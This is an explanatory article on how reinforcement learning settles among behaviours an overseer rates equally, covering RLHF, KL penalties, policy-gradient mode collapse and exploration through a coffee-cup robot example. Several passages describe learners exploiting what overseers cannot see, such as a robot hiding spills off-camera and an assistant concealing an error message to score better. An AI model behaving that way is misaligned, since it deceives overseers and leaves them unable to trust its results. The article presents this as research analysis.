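# How learners choose among behaviours that an overseer rates as equally good

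## What does it mean for several behaviours to satisfy an overseer equally?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that rates the result, and becomes more likely to repeat highly rated actions. For many tasks, however, nobody can write a sensible formula for the reward. It is hard to define mathematically what makes an answer helpful, or how a robot should behave in a busy kitchen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments instead of a formula. It became widely known through ChatGPT, and engineers also use it for image generation, computer games and robotics.

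Several behaviours will usually satisfy an overseer equally well. Someone who asks for a summary would be content with many different summaries, and someone who asks a robot for coffee may not care which way it goes round the table. When the feedback doesn't favour one of these behaviours over the others, something else determines which one the trained system adopts.

### How judgments train a system

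The learner is the system being trained, and its policy is its rule for choosing what to do. The overseer is the person whose judgments train the learner, or another system standing in for that person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy in general as the probability of each possible action in a given situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the whole reply.

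*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the procedure into three steps, which developers often repeat. First, the policy produces some behaviours and the overseer judges them, either by scoring each one or, more commonly, by picking the better of two. Engineers then use these judgments to train a reward model, a network that learns to imitate the overseer and can score any behaviour, including ones no person has seen. Finally, reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to produce behaviours that score well.

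The middle step is optional. When a program can check the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, the check can supply the reward.

To turn comparisons into scores, engineers need an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two behaviours, the chance that the overseer prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

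Under the formula, the overseer picks A about 88% of the time if A is worth two points more than B, and half the time if the two are worth the same. A tie therefore appears in comparison data as an even split. But an even split can also occur when two groups of overseers hold firm and opposite opinions. Casper and colleagues point out that current methods treat such disagreement as noise.

One more ingredient matters a good deal for ties. A language model does not begin reinforcement learning from nothing; it has already learned to write from a very large body of text. The model as it was before reinforcement learning began is the reference policy, and developers often penalise the learner for moving far away from it. They measure the distance by the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which for a new distribution P and an old distribution Q is

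KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

with the sum running over all possible behaviours x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when P puts weight on behaviours that were rare under Q. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the role of β: a large value keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one gives it more freedom to chase reward. The penalty has a practical purpose. Without it, language models in reinforcement learning often drift into nonsense that happens to score well.

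### A cup, a laptop and three kinds of tie

A robot carrying coffee past a laptop is a common example in this field. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), for instance, a simulated person pushes a robot arm back on course whenever it carries the cup over the computer. A simplified version of this scene shows what a tie is.

A robot must carry a full cup to a table, with a laptop in the way. The overseer checks only whether the cup arrives, and gives a reward of 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. At the start of training, the robot succeeds by going left of the laptop in 20% of its attempts, succeeds by going right in 10%, and fails in the other 70%. This distribution is the robot's reference policy, which earns an average reward of 0.3.

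Training can improve on this by removing the failures. Write L for the probability of a successful trip on the left and R for one on the right. The average reward is then simply L + R, and every policy for which L + R = 1 earns full marks: always left, always right, or a coin toss before each trip. The reward fixes the sum and leaves the split open. Whether training keeps the original two-to-one split or sharpens it into a single route depends on the details of the algorithm. (A robot that came to go left every time would have a KL divergence of log 5, about 1.6, from its starting point.)

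Left and right are tied in this example because the overseer rates them as equally good. A tie depends on the overseer's feedback, not on what the overseer ultimately wants, so very different circumstances can produce the same tie.

The overseer may not care which behaviour the robot chooses, which makes the tie an indifferent one. The laptop is safe on both routes, the routes take equally long, and the overseer would still rate them equally after a full account of each trip. Nothing is wrong with the feedback, and the overseer has no reason to regret either route.

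In an unseen tie, the overseer would care about the difference between the behaviours but lacks the information to detect it. Suppose the robot tips the cup slightly when it goes left, so that coffee splashes onto the laptop, and the overseer's camera covers only the table. Both trips end with the same picture of a delivered cup, and both earn 1. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the overseer receives an observation, forms a belief about what happened, and judges by the expected value under that belief. If each course of events produces one definite observation, two courses of events with the same observation must get the same score, however different their real value. The robot's own sensors may well register the splash, but that doesn't change the score. Casper and colleagues note that an overseer who has all the information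 on the screen, but too little time or attention to study it, is also in much the same position.

An untested tie arises if the laptop is absent throughout training. The robot crosses an empty table, the camera shows everything, and the overseer's marks are all correct. The tie is now between two rules for choosing paths, rather than between two paths. "Take the shortest way" and "take the shortest way that keeps liquids off electronics" produce the same movements on an empty table, and differ only when someone puts a laptop on it.

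*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of this in a small simulated world. A designer writes a reward for a robot that will travel over grass and dirt, and never thinks of lava. A reward that also penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour in all the places the designer had in mind, because none of them contained lava. The paper concludes that the robot should treat the two rewards as equally likely to be what the designer meant, even though the designer wrote only one.

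An untested tie does no harm during training because the table is empty and no laptop can get wet. Even a perfect overseer would give the same marks. The damage comes with the first laptop, and by then training is often over, so no further feedback corrects the rule. A second camera would show nothing new on the empty table, but placing a single laptop there during training might be enough. In the unseen tie, the laptop may be wet after the very first trip on the left, and a second camera would expose the problem at once.

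The three kinds can be very hard to tell apart from the outside. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study robots that learn from demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot how to do the task instead of rating its attempts. In their example, a person carries a coffee cup carefully but passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. The distance may be unimportant to the person, but it may also be that the person was busy keeping the cup upright, or that the training scenes hardly tested that aspect of the task. In their model, each feature of a trajectory (such as its distance from the laptop) has a weight θ, which expresses how much the person cares about it, and a factor β, which expresses how well the demonstrations reflect that care. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The probability of a demonstration depends only on the product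 βθ. If the product is close to zero, the data are the same whether the person did not care or did care but the demonstrations did not reflect it.

A learner needs outside information to choose among behaviours that the overseer rates equally. A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), sorts the features of a task into well-supervised, underspecified and irrelevant ones. It uses variation across demonstrations to help identify the underspecified features, and asks a language model what is likely to matter, given the task's description, to identify the irrelevant ones.

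### Ties and wrong rewards

When two behaviours tie, the overseer's signal doesn't favour either one, so the learner can choose the better one without scoring lower. A wrong reward, by contrast, favours the worse behaviour. If the splash scores higher than the clean trip, the learner has a reason to splash, and more training or a more capable learner will tend to make matters worse.

The literature makes a similar distinction under various names. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 document from Google DeepMind, traces misalignment to two sources, one in which the specification is incorrect and one in which it is underspecified.

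A specification is underspecified when several goals fit it equally well on the training data but differ on new data. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a system can come to pursue an unintended goal in this way even when all the feedback it received was correct.

A reward that leaves two behaviours tied can easily become one that favours the wrong behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase in its path. Such a reward implicitly treats the vase as irrelevant, so even a tiny advantage for the task may be enough for the robot to knock it over. In the cup robot's case, the advantage can come from discounting. Many reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, for example by 1% per time step. If the left route takes 10 steps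 and the right one 12, a delivered cup is worth 0.904 on the left and 0.886 on the right. This small difference breaks the tie, although the overseer never expressed a view on speed. If the left route also wets the laptop, the reward is now wrong because it favours that route.

A tie that exists because the overseer can't see a difference can turn into a preference in the same way. Suppose the overseer starts to deduct marks for visible drips. A trip that leaves two drips on the table, where the overseer can see them, now scores lower than one that leaves them on the laptop, outside the picture. Lang and colleagues give a software example, in which an assistant that hides an error message looks better to the user than one that lets it appear.

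### What could decide

If the overseer's feedback leaves left and right exactly level, three influences are the main candidates for deciding between them.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over another that fits its training equally well. The idea goes back to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts his argument that agreement with the training examples is never enough to select one generalization among the many that agree with them. This broad definition would cover nearly everything, so it is useful to reserve the term for tendencies that would remain if the learner had tried all the options equally often. The obvious sources are the structure of the network, the rule for updating it and the knowledge it brings from earlier training. This account predicts that if wide, smooth curves are easier for the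 robot's network to produce, the robot should settle on the side with the wider curve, even after an engineer has forced it to practise both. On the empty table, it would probably learn the simpler rule, "take the shortest way", and later carry its cup straight over the laptop.

Reward-model extrapolation requires a reward model, so suppose the engineers replace the arrival check with one. They fit it to comparisons between early trips, in which successes on the left outnumber successes on the right by two to one. The model might score trips higher for arriving and, by accident, slightly higher for being on the left. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.3 points between the routes would correspond to a 57% preference for the left. An indifferent overseer who makes 100 such comparisons would have about a one-in-ten chance of favouring the left at least 57 times, so the data would hardly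 rule out the gap. Reward-model extrapolation predicts that the robot will take the higher-scoring route, and that a reward model fitted to different comparisons could lead the same learner to take the other one.

The reward model shapes the policy only during training. If laptops were missing from the comparisons but present when the robot practised, the reward model had to score laptop scenes without having been trained on any, and those scores shaped the robot's behaviour. If laptops were also missing from practice, the reward model's scores for laptop scenes never affected the policy, so something else must explain how the robot behaves around laptops.

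Exploration means which behaviours the learner tries during training, and how often. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the robot has done. In its first ten attempts, if the policy has not yet changed, the robot has a 35% chance of never succeeding on the right, but only an 11% chance of never succeeding on the left. The left route is therefore likely to be reinforced earlier and more often. If exploration decides the outcome, the robot will tend to end up on the left, and it would tend to end up on the right if the starting figures were reversed. In this set-up, the accidental credit in the reward model also favours the left, and the wider curve may lie there too, so an engineer who only watched the finished robot go left could not tell which influence had decided its route.

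## When rewards are exactly equal, which behaviour does reinforcement learning settle on?

The robot with the coffee cup earns 1 for a delivery on either side of the laptop and 0 for a failure. Suppose this tie is exact, with no accidental preference from a reward model and no effect from discounting, and that the robot practises enough on both sides to learn from each. How often the trained robot goes left or right then depends on the algorithm's update rule, which turns each reward into a change in the policy.

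### Why the reward leaves the split open

Much of the recent work on exact ties concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores a language model's replies 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. A mathematics problem usually allows many correct replies that differ in reasoning or just in wording, and they all earn the same reward.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that any policy is optimal if it puts all its probability on correct replies. Similarly, once the cup robot no longer fails, it earns full marks for any split between left and right. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes this as a flat landscape, on which a model that always gives the same correct answer gets the same score as one that sometimes gives each of the correct answers.

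A developer who watches only the average reward therefore can't tell these policies apart, but repeated sampling can reveal the difference. Researchers compare Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, with Pass@64, the share it solves at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning usually raises Pass@1, but Lochab and colleagues and Dymetman both cite studies in which success over many attempts got worse, sometimes falling below that of the model before training. This is a typical symptom of collapse, in which a policy concentrates on one or a few of several equally rewarded behaviours. Extra attempts solve few additional problems if they are nearly the same as the first.

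### How plain policy gradient sharpens a preference

The simplest family of reinforcement learning algorithms, policy gradient, repeatedly changes the policy in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. What this direction is depends on how the policy stores its probabilities. Most systems use a softmax: each behaviour i has a score z_i, and its probability is

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_k).

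In a neural network, the scores depend on shared weights, but the main effect appears even in the simplest case, where training adjusts each score directly.

Write J for the average reward, which in the cup example is the success rate. A small increase in z_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_k at the rate p_i p_k. The effect on the average reward is therefore p_i r_i − p_i Σ p_k r_k, and training in very small steps follows

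dz_i/dt = p_i (r_i − J).

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive this equation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* and trace collapse to the factor p_i. The other factor, r_i − J, is the advantage, or how much better a behaviour does than the current average. Left and right always have the same advantage, 1 − J. But the robot learns from a route only when it takes that route, so a route it takes twice as often contributes twice as much to the update. At the start of training, the score for left rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the score for right at 0.07. The ratio of left's probability to right's is e^(z_left − z_right), so it grows from the first step.

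A conserved quantity shows how far this goes. From the equation above, e^(−z_left) and e^(−z_right) both fall at the rate (1 − J)/Σ e^(z_k). Since they fall equally fast, their difference

e^(−z_left) − e^(−z_right)

stays constant throughout training. If the starting scores are the logarithms of the starting probabilities, the constant is 1/0.2 − 1/0.1 = −5. As the success rate approaches 100%, z_left grows without limit and e^(−z_left) shrinks to zero, so e^(−z_right) has to approach 5. The score for right therefore levels off at −log 5, while the score for left keeps rising.

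The sum of the three scores also stays constant, which is enough to work out the whole path:

| Success rate | Left | Right | Failure | Left : right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 20% | 10% | 70% | 2 : 1 |
| 50% | 35.5% | 14.5% | 50% | 2.4 : 1 |
| 93.3% | 80.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 6 : 1 |
| 99% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 14 : 1 |
| 99.93% | 98.0% | 1.9% | 0.07% | 51 : 1 |

Use of the right-hand route rises at first, peaks at about 17% when the robot succeeds in three attempts out of four, and then declines. A developer who stopped training at 93% would still see the robot use both sides, and might not suspect that more training would nearly eliminate one of them.

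The ratio has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. Late in training it is roughly 1.3 divided by the square root of the failure rate, so the failure rate must fall a hundredfold for the ratio to rise tenfold. For exact ties, growth is slower than the exponential growth Sinha and colleagues describe, because the advantage 1 − J shrinks as the failures disappear. The drift therefore needs failures to continue. If the robot had succeeded every time from the start, neither route would have had an advantage and the average update would have left the split unchanged.

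Many language-model developers use a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It draws a group of replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. For a single prompt and a large group, the division changes only how fast the policy moves along its path, so the table would look the same. Late in training, the replies in a small group will often all be correct, and the update from that group is then zero, which can slow the drift considerably.

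Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO in a small grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by only 7. The learner found both early on, but by the end of training it went to the first almost every time, even though the researchers had added a bonus for random behaviour. It settled on the destination with more paths because it had reached that one more often at the start.

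### Updates that keep the ratio

A different update rule removes the drift altogether. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, in the sense of KL divergence, whereas plain policy gradient measures it by how much the scores change. For a softmax with freely adjustable scores, this cancels the factor p_i and leaves

dz_i/dt = r_i − J.

The scores for left and right now rise at the same speed, so the difference between them stays constant and left stays twice as likely as right. The reward, the starting policy and the assumption of unlimited practice are the same as before, but the robot now ends with probabilities of 2/3 for left, 1/3 for right and 0 for failure.

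Collapse in the cup example is therefore hard to attribute to a single influence. Exploration determines how often the robot tries each route, but whether the more frequent route becomes even more frequent depends on the update rule, which is part of the learner's inductive bias.

A penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy also preserves the ratio, at least in theory. With the penalty, the learner maximises Σ p_i r_i − β Σ p_i log(p_i/π_i), where π_i is the reference policy's probability for behaviour i. At the maximum, r_i − β log(p_i/π_i) must be the same for every behaviour, because otherwise the learner could gain by shifting probability from one to another. Solving for p_i gives

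p_i ∝ π_i · e^(r_i/β).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two behaviours have equal rewards, the exponential in this formula multiplies both of their reference probabilities by the same number, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference for any β. In the cup example, the success rate is 54% at β = 1 and 99.99% at β = 0.1, but the robot goes left twice as often as right in both cases.

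As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with its failures removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. It has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy of any policy that never fails. Any positive penalty, however weak, makes the optimal policy unique, whereas with no penalty (β = 0) every policy that never fails is equally good.

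Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, arrived at a formula of the same form by changing the update instead of the objective. Standard algorithms compare a reward with the average that the learner currently expects in that situation. Because this average moves as the policy changes, an action that always earns the same reward can keep looking better than average and keep becoming more likely. In their version, the learner compares the reward with what it already expects from that particular action. Once it has learned that a delivery on the left earns 1, further deliveries on the left match its expectation and no longer change the policy.

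In the simplest version of this scheme, the score of each action rises by exactly its reward. The cup robot would end with the same policy as under a KL penalty with β = 1. It would keep the 2:1 ratio, but it would also still fail 46% of the time unless the engineers made the reward larger. There is little practical evidence. Einhorn trained a very small network to play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. A standard algorithm quickly learned the optimal strategy of alternating between cooperation and defection. The modified algorithm kept a mixed strategy, but the results varied between runs and seemed to drift slowly towards pure chance.

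### How chance picks a winner from an even start

Suppose now that the robot starts with a 15% chance of going left and a 15% chance of going right. The equation for plain policy gradient then predicts no drift, because the two scores always rise at the same speed. But the equation describes an average over infinitely many attempts, and real training uses small batches. In a batch of eight attempts, there is a 74% chance that one side will have more successes than the other. The update makes that side slightly more likely in the next batch. The ordinary drift then tends to widen the lead, although an unlucky batch can still reverse it while it is small.

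Lochab and colleagues simulated a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, so that they could read every probability directly. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. When the probabilities of the three correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the policy collapsed onto the initially most likely one in all five runs. The same happened from a much less uneven ratio of 1.5:1.2:1. When the three started exactly equal, the policy still collapsed onto a single output in every run, but the output varied. It was one of the three in three runs, and each of the other two in one run.

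A developer can investigate why a behaviour won by training the same system several times with different random seeds. If the same behaviour wins every time, something systematic favours it, such as a head start in the reference policy. If the winner varies, probably no behaviour had much of an advantage and chance decided. Five runs are too few to measure precisely how often each behaviour wins.

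Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove a similar result for a learner with several equally good options and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, both GRPO and REINFORCE, the most basic policy gradient algorithm, end up choosing only one of the good options. With the penalty, REINFORCE keeps the good options in their initial proportions.

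### RL's Razor

A theorem in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) seems to contradict the results above. It states that policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting policy in KL divergence, even without an explicit penalty. In the cup example, that policy would keep the 2:1 ratio. Its divergence from the start is log(1/0.3) = 1.20, compared with 1.61 for always going left and 2.30 for always going right. But according to the calculation above, plain policy gradient converges to always going left.

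The two results assume different kinds of training step. In the *RL's Razor* proof, the learner alternates between removing the failures from its current policy, which turns (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) into a target of (2/3, 1/3, 0), and fitting its policy to that target. If the fit is complete, the ratio of left to right stays the same and the robot reaches the closest optimal policy in a single round. Actual policy gradient takes only a small step towards the target before it collects new attempts and computes a new target. In the cup example, each small step raises the score for left by more than the score for right, so the next target favours left more strongly.

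The detailed version of the theorem allows incomplete fits if their errors add up to a finite total. Small softmax steps in the cup example don't meet this condition. Late in training, the error at each step is about equal to the failure rate, which falls in proportion to 1/t, so the sum of the errors grows without limit. The condition also seems too weak for the conclusion. If one early, incomplete step changes the ratio to 8:3 and every later fit is complete, the total error is finite, but the robot stays at 8:3 instead of returning to 2:1. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that the policies a neural network can represent do not generally form the kind of family their proof requires.

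So the derivation of collapse describes the cup robot correctly, and the theorem does not apply to the robot. The experiments in *RL's Razor* are still informative, because they support a weaker claim. They compare how much of its earlier abilities a model loses when it learns a new task through reinforcement learning and through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate supplied answers.

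In one of their tasks, ParityMNIST, a small network looks at a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all equally correct for a picture of a 4. The researchers first trained the network on both this task and recognising items of clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For this further training they used either reinforcement learning, which rewarded every digit of the right parity, or supervised fine-tuning, which imposed an arbitrary choice, such as 0 for all even digits and 1 for all odd ones.

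At the same accuracy on digits, the network forgot less under reinforcement learning. Across all the training methods, the KL divergence between the old and new policies predicted how much the network forgot, with an R² of 0.96 (1 is a perfect prediction). A three-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with an R² of 0.71. So did a robot-control model that the researchers trained to pick up a can in simulation and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

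The R² values measure how well distance predicts forgetting, not which of the five tied digits the network came to prefer. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the fully correct policy closest to the original network and trained the network to imitate it. The network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning did not reach the closest policy.

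In the cup example, reinforcement learning can collapse onto one of the robot's two routes and still leave the robot closer to its starting policy than imitation does. A robot that drifts to the left under policy gradient approaches a divergence of 1.61, while a robot that imitates a teacher who happens to demonstrate only the right-hand route ends up at 2.30.

### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

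Sinha and colleagues claim that their equation for the ratio holds with or without KL regularization, as long as the learner still maximises expected reward. This condition greatly weakens the claim, because a learner with a KL penalty maximises a different objective. The formula from GX-Chen and colleagues applies to that objective, and under it tied behaviours keep their reference ratio. Dang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about where training converges. In theory, then, the penalty does change the ratio.

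In practice, reinforcement learning can settle on one behaviour even when another earns the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both, using several penalty strengths and random seeds. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers. In most of those runs that answer was 1, which the model had favoured before training.

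The formula could account for some of these runs. If the reference policy strongly favours 1, a policy that keeps the ratio will hardly ever output 2, which is part of what the paper's title means by "designed to mode collapse". But the formula can't explain the runs that ended on 2, because with equal rewards the optimum never ranks the less likely answer above the more likely one. Something about the path of training must have kept those runs from reaching the optimum, and chance in the sampling is an obvious candidate.

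This may be partly because the penalty acts slowly. If the cup robot with β = 0.01 has already drifted to 98% left and 2% right, with practically no failures, the penalty pulls the logarithm of the ratio back towards 2:1 at a rate of about 0.001 per unit of training time. At the start of training, plain policy gradient pushed it the other way at 0.07, more than fifty times as fast. With unlimited time and exact updates, the penalty would eventually bring the ratio back to 2:1, but with finite batches the robot may have stopped trying the right-hand route by then.

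Dymetman gives another reason, which is that the network may lack the kind of coordination needed to represent the filtered model. A network can usually learn to repeat one correct answer much more easily than to reproduce all of them in the right proportions. As β shrinks, even a small gain in the success rate outweighs a large loss of variety, so the best policy the network can represent can be a collapsed one.

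Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the last. At β = 0.5, it gave the sequence 000 a probability of 37% and spread the rest widely. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% to 000, 111 and 222 combined, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the six correct sequences that contain two different symbols.

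Dymetman trained a more flexible policy, which could represent the filtered model exactly, by gradient ascent from the starting model. It still collapsed at small β. This fits the cup example, in which the early push towards success distorts the ratio long before the penalty can correct it. A developer who relies on a KL penalty to keep tied behaviours in proportion should therefore measure the proportions after training.

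### Repairs that aim for an even split

If the factor p_i causes the drift, one remedy is to divide it out. Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, in which the learner divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome that earned it. The equation for the scores becomes

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i Σ r_k.

In the cup example, the scores for the two routes change at the rates 1 − 2p_left and 1 − 2p_right. A route's score falls when its probability is above half and rises when it is below half, so the robot settles on an even split. At the start, the score for right rises at 0.8 and the score for left at 0.6, whereas under plain policy gradient the score for left rises faster.

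The researchers estimate the probability of an outcome from its share of the current group of replies. They tested the method on puzzles with a known list of correct answers, and measured what fraction of the list a language model could produce:

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical expressions | 10% | 61% |

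These gains are large, but they depend on settings. With groups of only four replies, the figure for causal graphs was just under 18%, barely better than GRPO, because so few replies give a very rough estimate of how common an answer is. The method also needs a way to recognise when two replies amount to the same outcome, which is easy for graphs but much harder for essays.

Sinha and colleagues also report gains in a search for drug-like molecules, but these deserve more caution. On one of the two tasks, their baseline algorithm found one molecule above the lower quality threshold, while their method found 1,478. GX-Chen and colleagues, who used reward functions from the same earlier work, report 5,433 molecules for that baseline on the task of the same name. The two groups may have used different budgets and settings, but this discrepancy makes it hard to know how much of the improvement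 comes from the new method.

Inverse probability scaling produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. When rewards are not just 0 or 1, an answer worth 0.5 would therefore appear half as often as an answer worth 1. An overseer who wants variety among the best answers may not want the mediocre ones as well.

Lochab and colleagues avoid this by applying their correction only to correct replies. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), maximises

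log Z − τ · KL(u‖q),

where Z is the total probability of correct replies, q is the policy's distribution among them, and u is an even distribution over the same replies. The first term rewards correctness. The second is a penalty that disappears only when all correct replies are equally likely, and τ sets its strength. In practice, the algorithm takes the credit that GRPO would give to the correct replies in a group and moves some of it from common replies to rare ones. A bonus for randomness in general is a poorer tool, because it also encourages wrong replies. In the simulation with 20 outputs, a stronger bonus of that kind led to more errors.

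On five sets of competition mathematics problems, UCPO raised the average Pass@64 of three language models by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points compared with GRPO. Pass@1 fell by two points for the smallest model and hardly changed for the other two. For each model, the best of the other methods for preserving variety scored within a point of UCPO's average Pass@64. The experiments therefore provide good evidence for correcting the collapse, but weaker evidence for choosing UCPO over the other methods.

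A third method, from GX-Chen and colleagues, keeps the KL penalty and adjusts the rewards instead. It finds the good answer that is most likely under the reference policy and gives every other good answer a bonus of β times the logarithm of how many times less likely it is. For the cup robot, a delivery on the right would earn 1 + β log 2. In the formula for the optimum, this bonus doubles the weight of the right-hand route and exactly cancels its initial disadvantage. In the task with the answers 1 and 2, many runs with this adjustment learned to give both about equally often.

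The overseer's feedback gives no reason to prefer an even split over a collapsed policy, so these methods need a separate justification. Lochab and colleagues offer one based on robustness. If a later change rules out one of the robot's routes, and nobody knows in advance which, an even policy keeps half its successes. A policy with a 2:1 ratio may keep only a third, and a collapsed policy may keep none.

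The argument assumes that all the tied behaviours are acceptable, but in an unseen tie, one of them does damage that the overseer cannot detect. Suppose that at the start, 1% of the robot's successful trips follow a route that wets the laptop. Plain policy gradient would make that route rarer, and a ratio-keeping update would leave it at 1%. A method that aims for an even split would raise it to 50%, and the reward would not reveal the damage.

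### From automatic checkers to human raters

Almost all of these experiments use an automatic checker in place of a human rater. The same mathematics applies to human ratings because it requires only that each behaviour has a numerical reward and that two of the rewards are equal. If a person gives both routes a mark of 1, the robot's scores follow the same equations as if a sensor on the table had registered the cup.

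Direct evidence from learned rewards is scarcer and more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train a small chat model on creative requests, with a reward model scoring the replies. After training, replies to a given request were less varied in meaning (the diversity score fell from 0.220 to 0.193) but more varied in wording (0.413 to 0.497). Their adjusted rewards further increased the variety of wording but did not restore the variety of meaning. Exact ties are also less common with learned rewards, because a reward model seldom gives two behaviours the same score.

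## How much depends on which behaviours the learner tries?

Training can strengthen a route only after the cup robot has taken it. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that it turns up at least once in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a behaviour has probability p = 0.001 on each attempt, a group of K = 16 attempts has about a 1.6% chance of including it. The learner would need about 43 such groups for an even chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and almost 190 for a 95% chance.

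Training often stops well before that. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on puzzles with several correct solutions. Each training puzzle came up eight times, and the model made 16 attempts each time, for a total of 128. A solution whose probability stayed at 0.1% per attempt would have had a 12% chance of appearing at least once during training.

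### Why a rare solution seldom returns

Suppose the cup robot has a third safe route, round the far end of the kitchen, with a starting probability of 0.1%. As long as the robot doesn't take this route, an algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward leaves the route's score exactly where it was. Its probability still changes as the other scores do. If left, right and failure follow the average path calculated earlier for plain policy gradient, the third route fares as follows:

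| Success rate | Probability of the third route | Chance of seeing it in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 0.100% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0.123% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 0.035% | 0.56% |
| 99.93% | 0.010% | 0.16% |

The route becomes slightly more likely at first, because the failures lose probability and the other behaviours share it. Once failures are rare, the rising score for left reduces the probability of every other behaviour, including the route.

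A successful behaviour discovered late in training also often has no effect on the learner, because a group of attempts with equal rewards produces no update. At a success rate of 99%, there is an 86% chance that the other 15 attempts in the group all succeed too. More generally, d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the expected update to a solution's score is at most proportional to the solution's probability, so it shrinks as the solution becomes rarer.

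Correct answers can disappear in this way. In one of their runs, a seven-billion-parameter model learned to solve equations by choosing steps from a menu. The share of test problems it solved within eight attempts rose from 23% to 37%, then fell to zero less than a third of the way through training and stayed there. Once a learner stops succeeding, it has no rewarded attempts to learn from. This single run shows that such a loss can happen, but not how often.

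### The starting model, the order of discovery and the number of attempts

The starting model can influence the outcome because it affects which behaviours the learner tries. A softmax gives every possible reply some probability, but a solution with a probability of one in a billion is practically unreachable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, adds that finite sampling can shrink the range of solutions that training encounters.

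The outcome also depends on the order in which the learner finds solutions. If two solutions have probabilities of 0.2% and 0.1%, the less likely one will come first one time in three. If a few updates then raise its probability fivefold before the other appears, it becomes the more likely of the two. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO generally reinforces the first high-reward solution it finds and then stops exploring for others.

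They trace this to the objective. In their analysis, reward maximisation is the limiting case of matching a target distribution, and in the limit the target puts all its weight on the best solution. This explains why a learner would abandon a slightly worse solution. But if several solutions tie for best, the limiting target splits its weight evenly among them, so the objective can't explain why only one survives. That explanation has to come from the path of training, including which solution the learner found first.

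The number of attempts per update matters less than one might expect. d'Aliberti and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two correct answers to the same puzzle are different solutions. This chance is 0 if the model always gives the same solution and 0.5 if it splits its answers evenly between two. With 16 attempts per update, their smallest model ended training at 0.004, averaged over five types of puzzle. With 24 attempts, it ended at 0.008. That increase in attempts would raise the chance of seeing a solution the model gives 0.1% of the time from 1.6% to 2.4%. Training 50% longer with 16 attempts per update gave 0.013.

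### Five styles of database query

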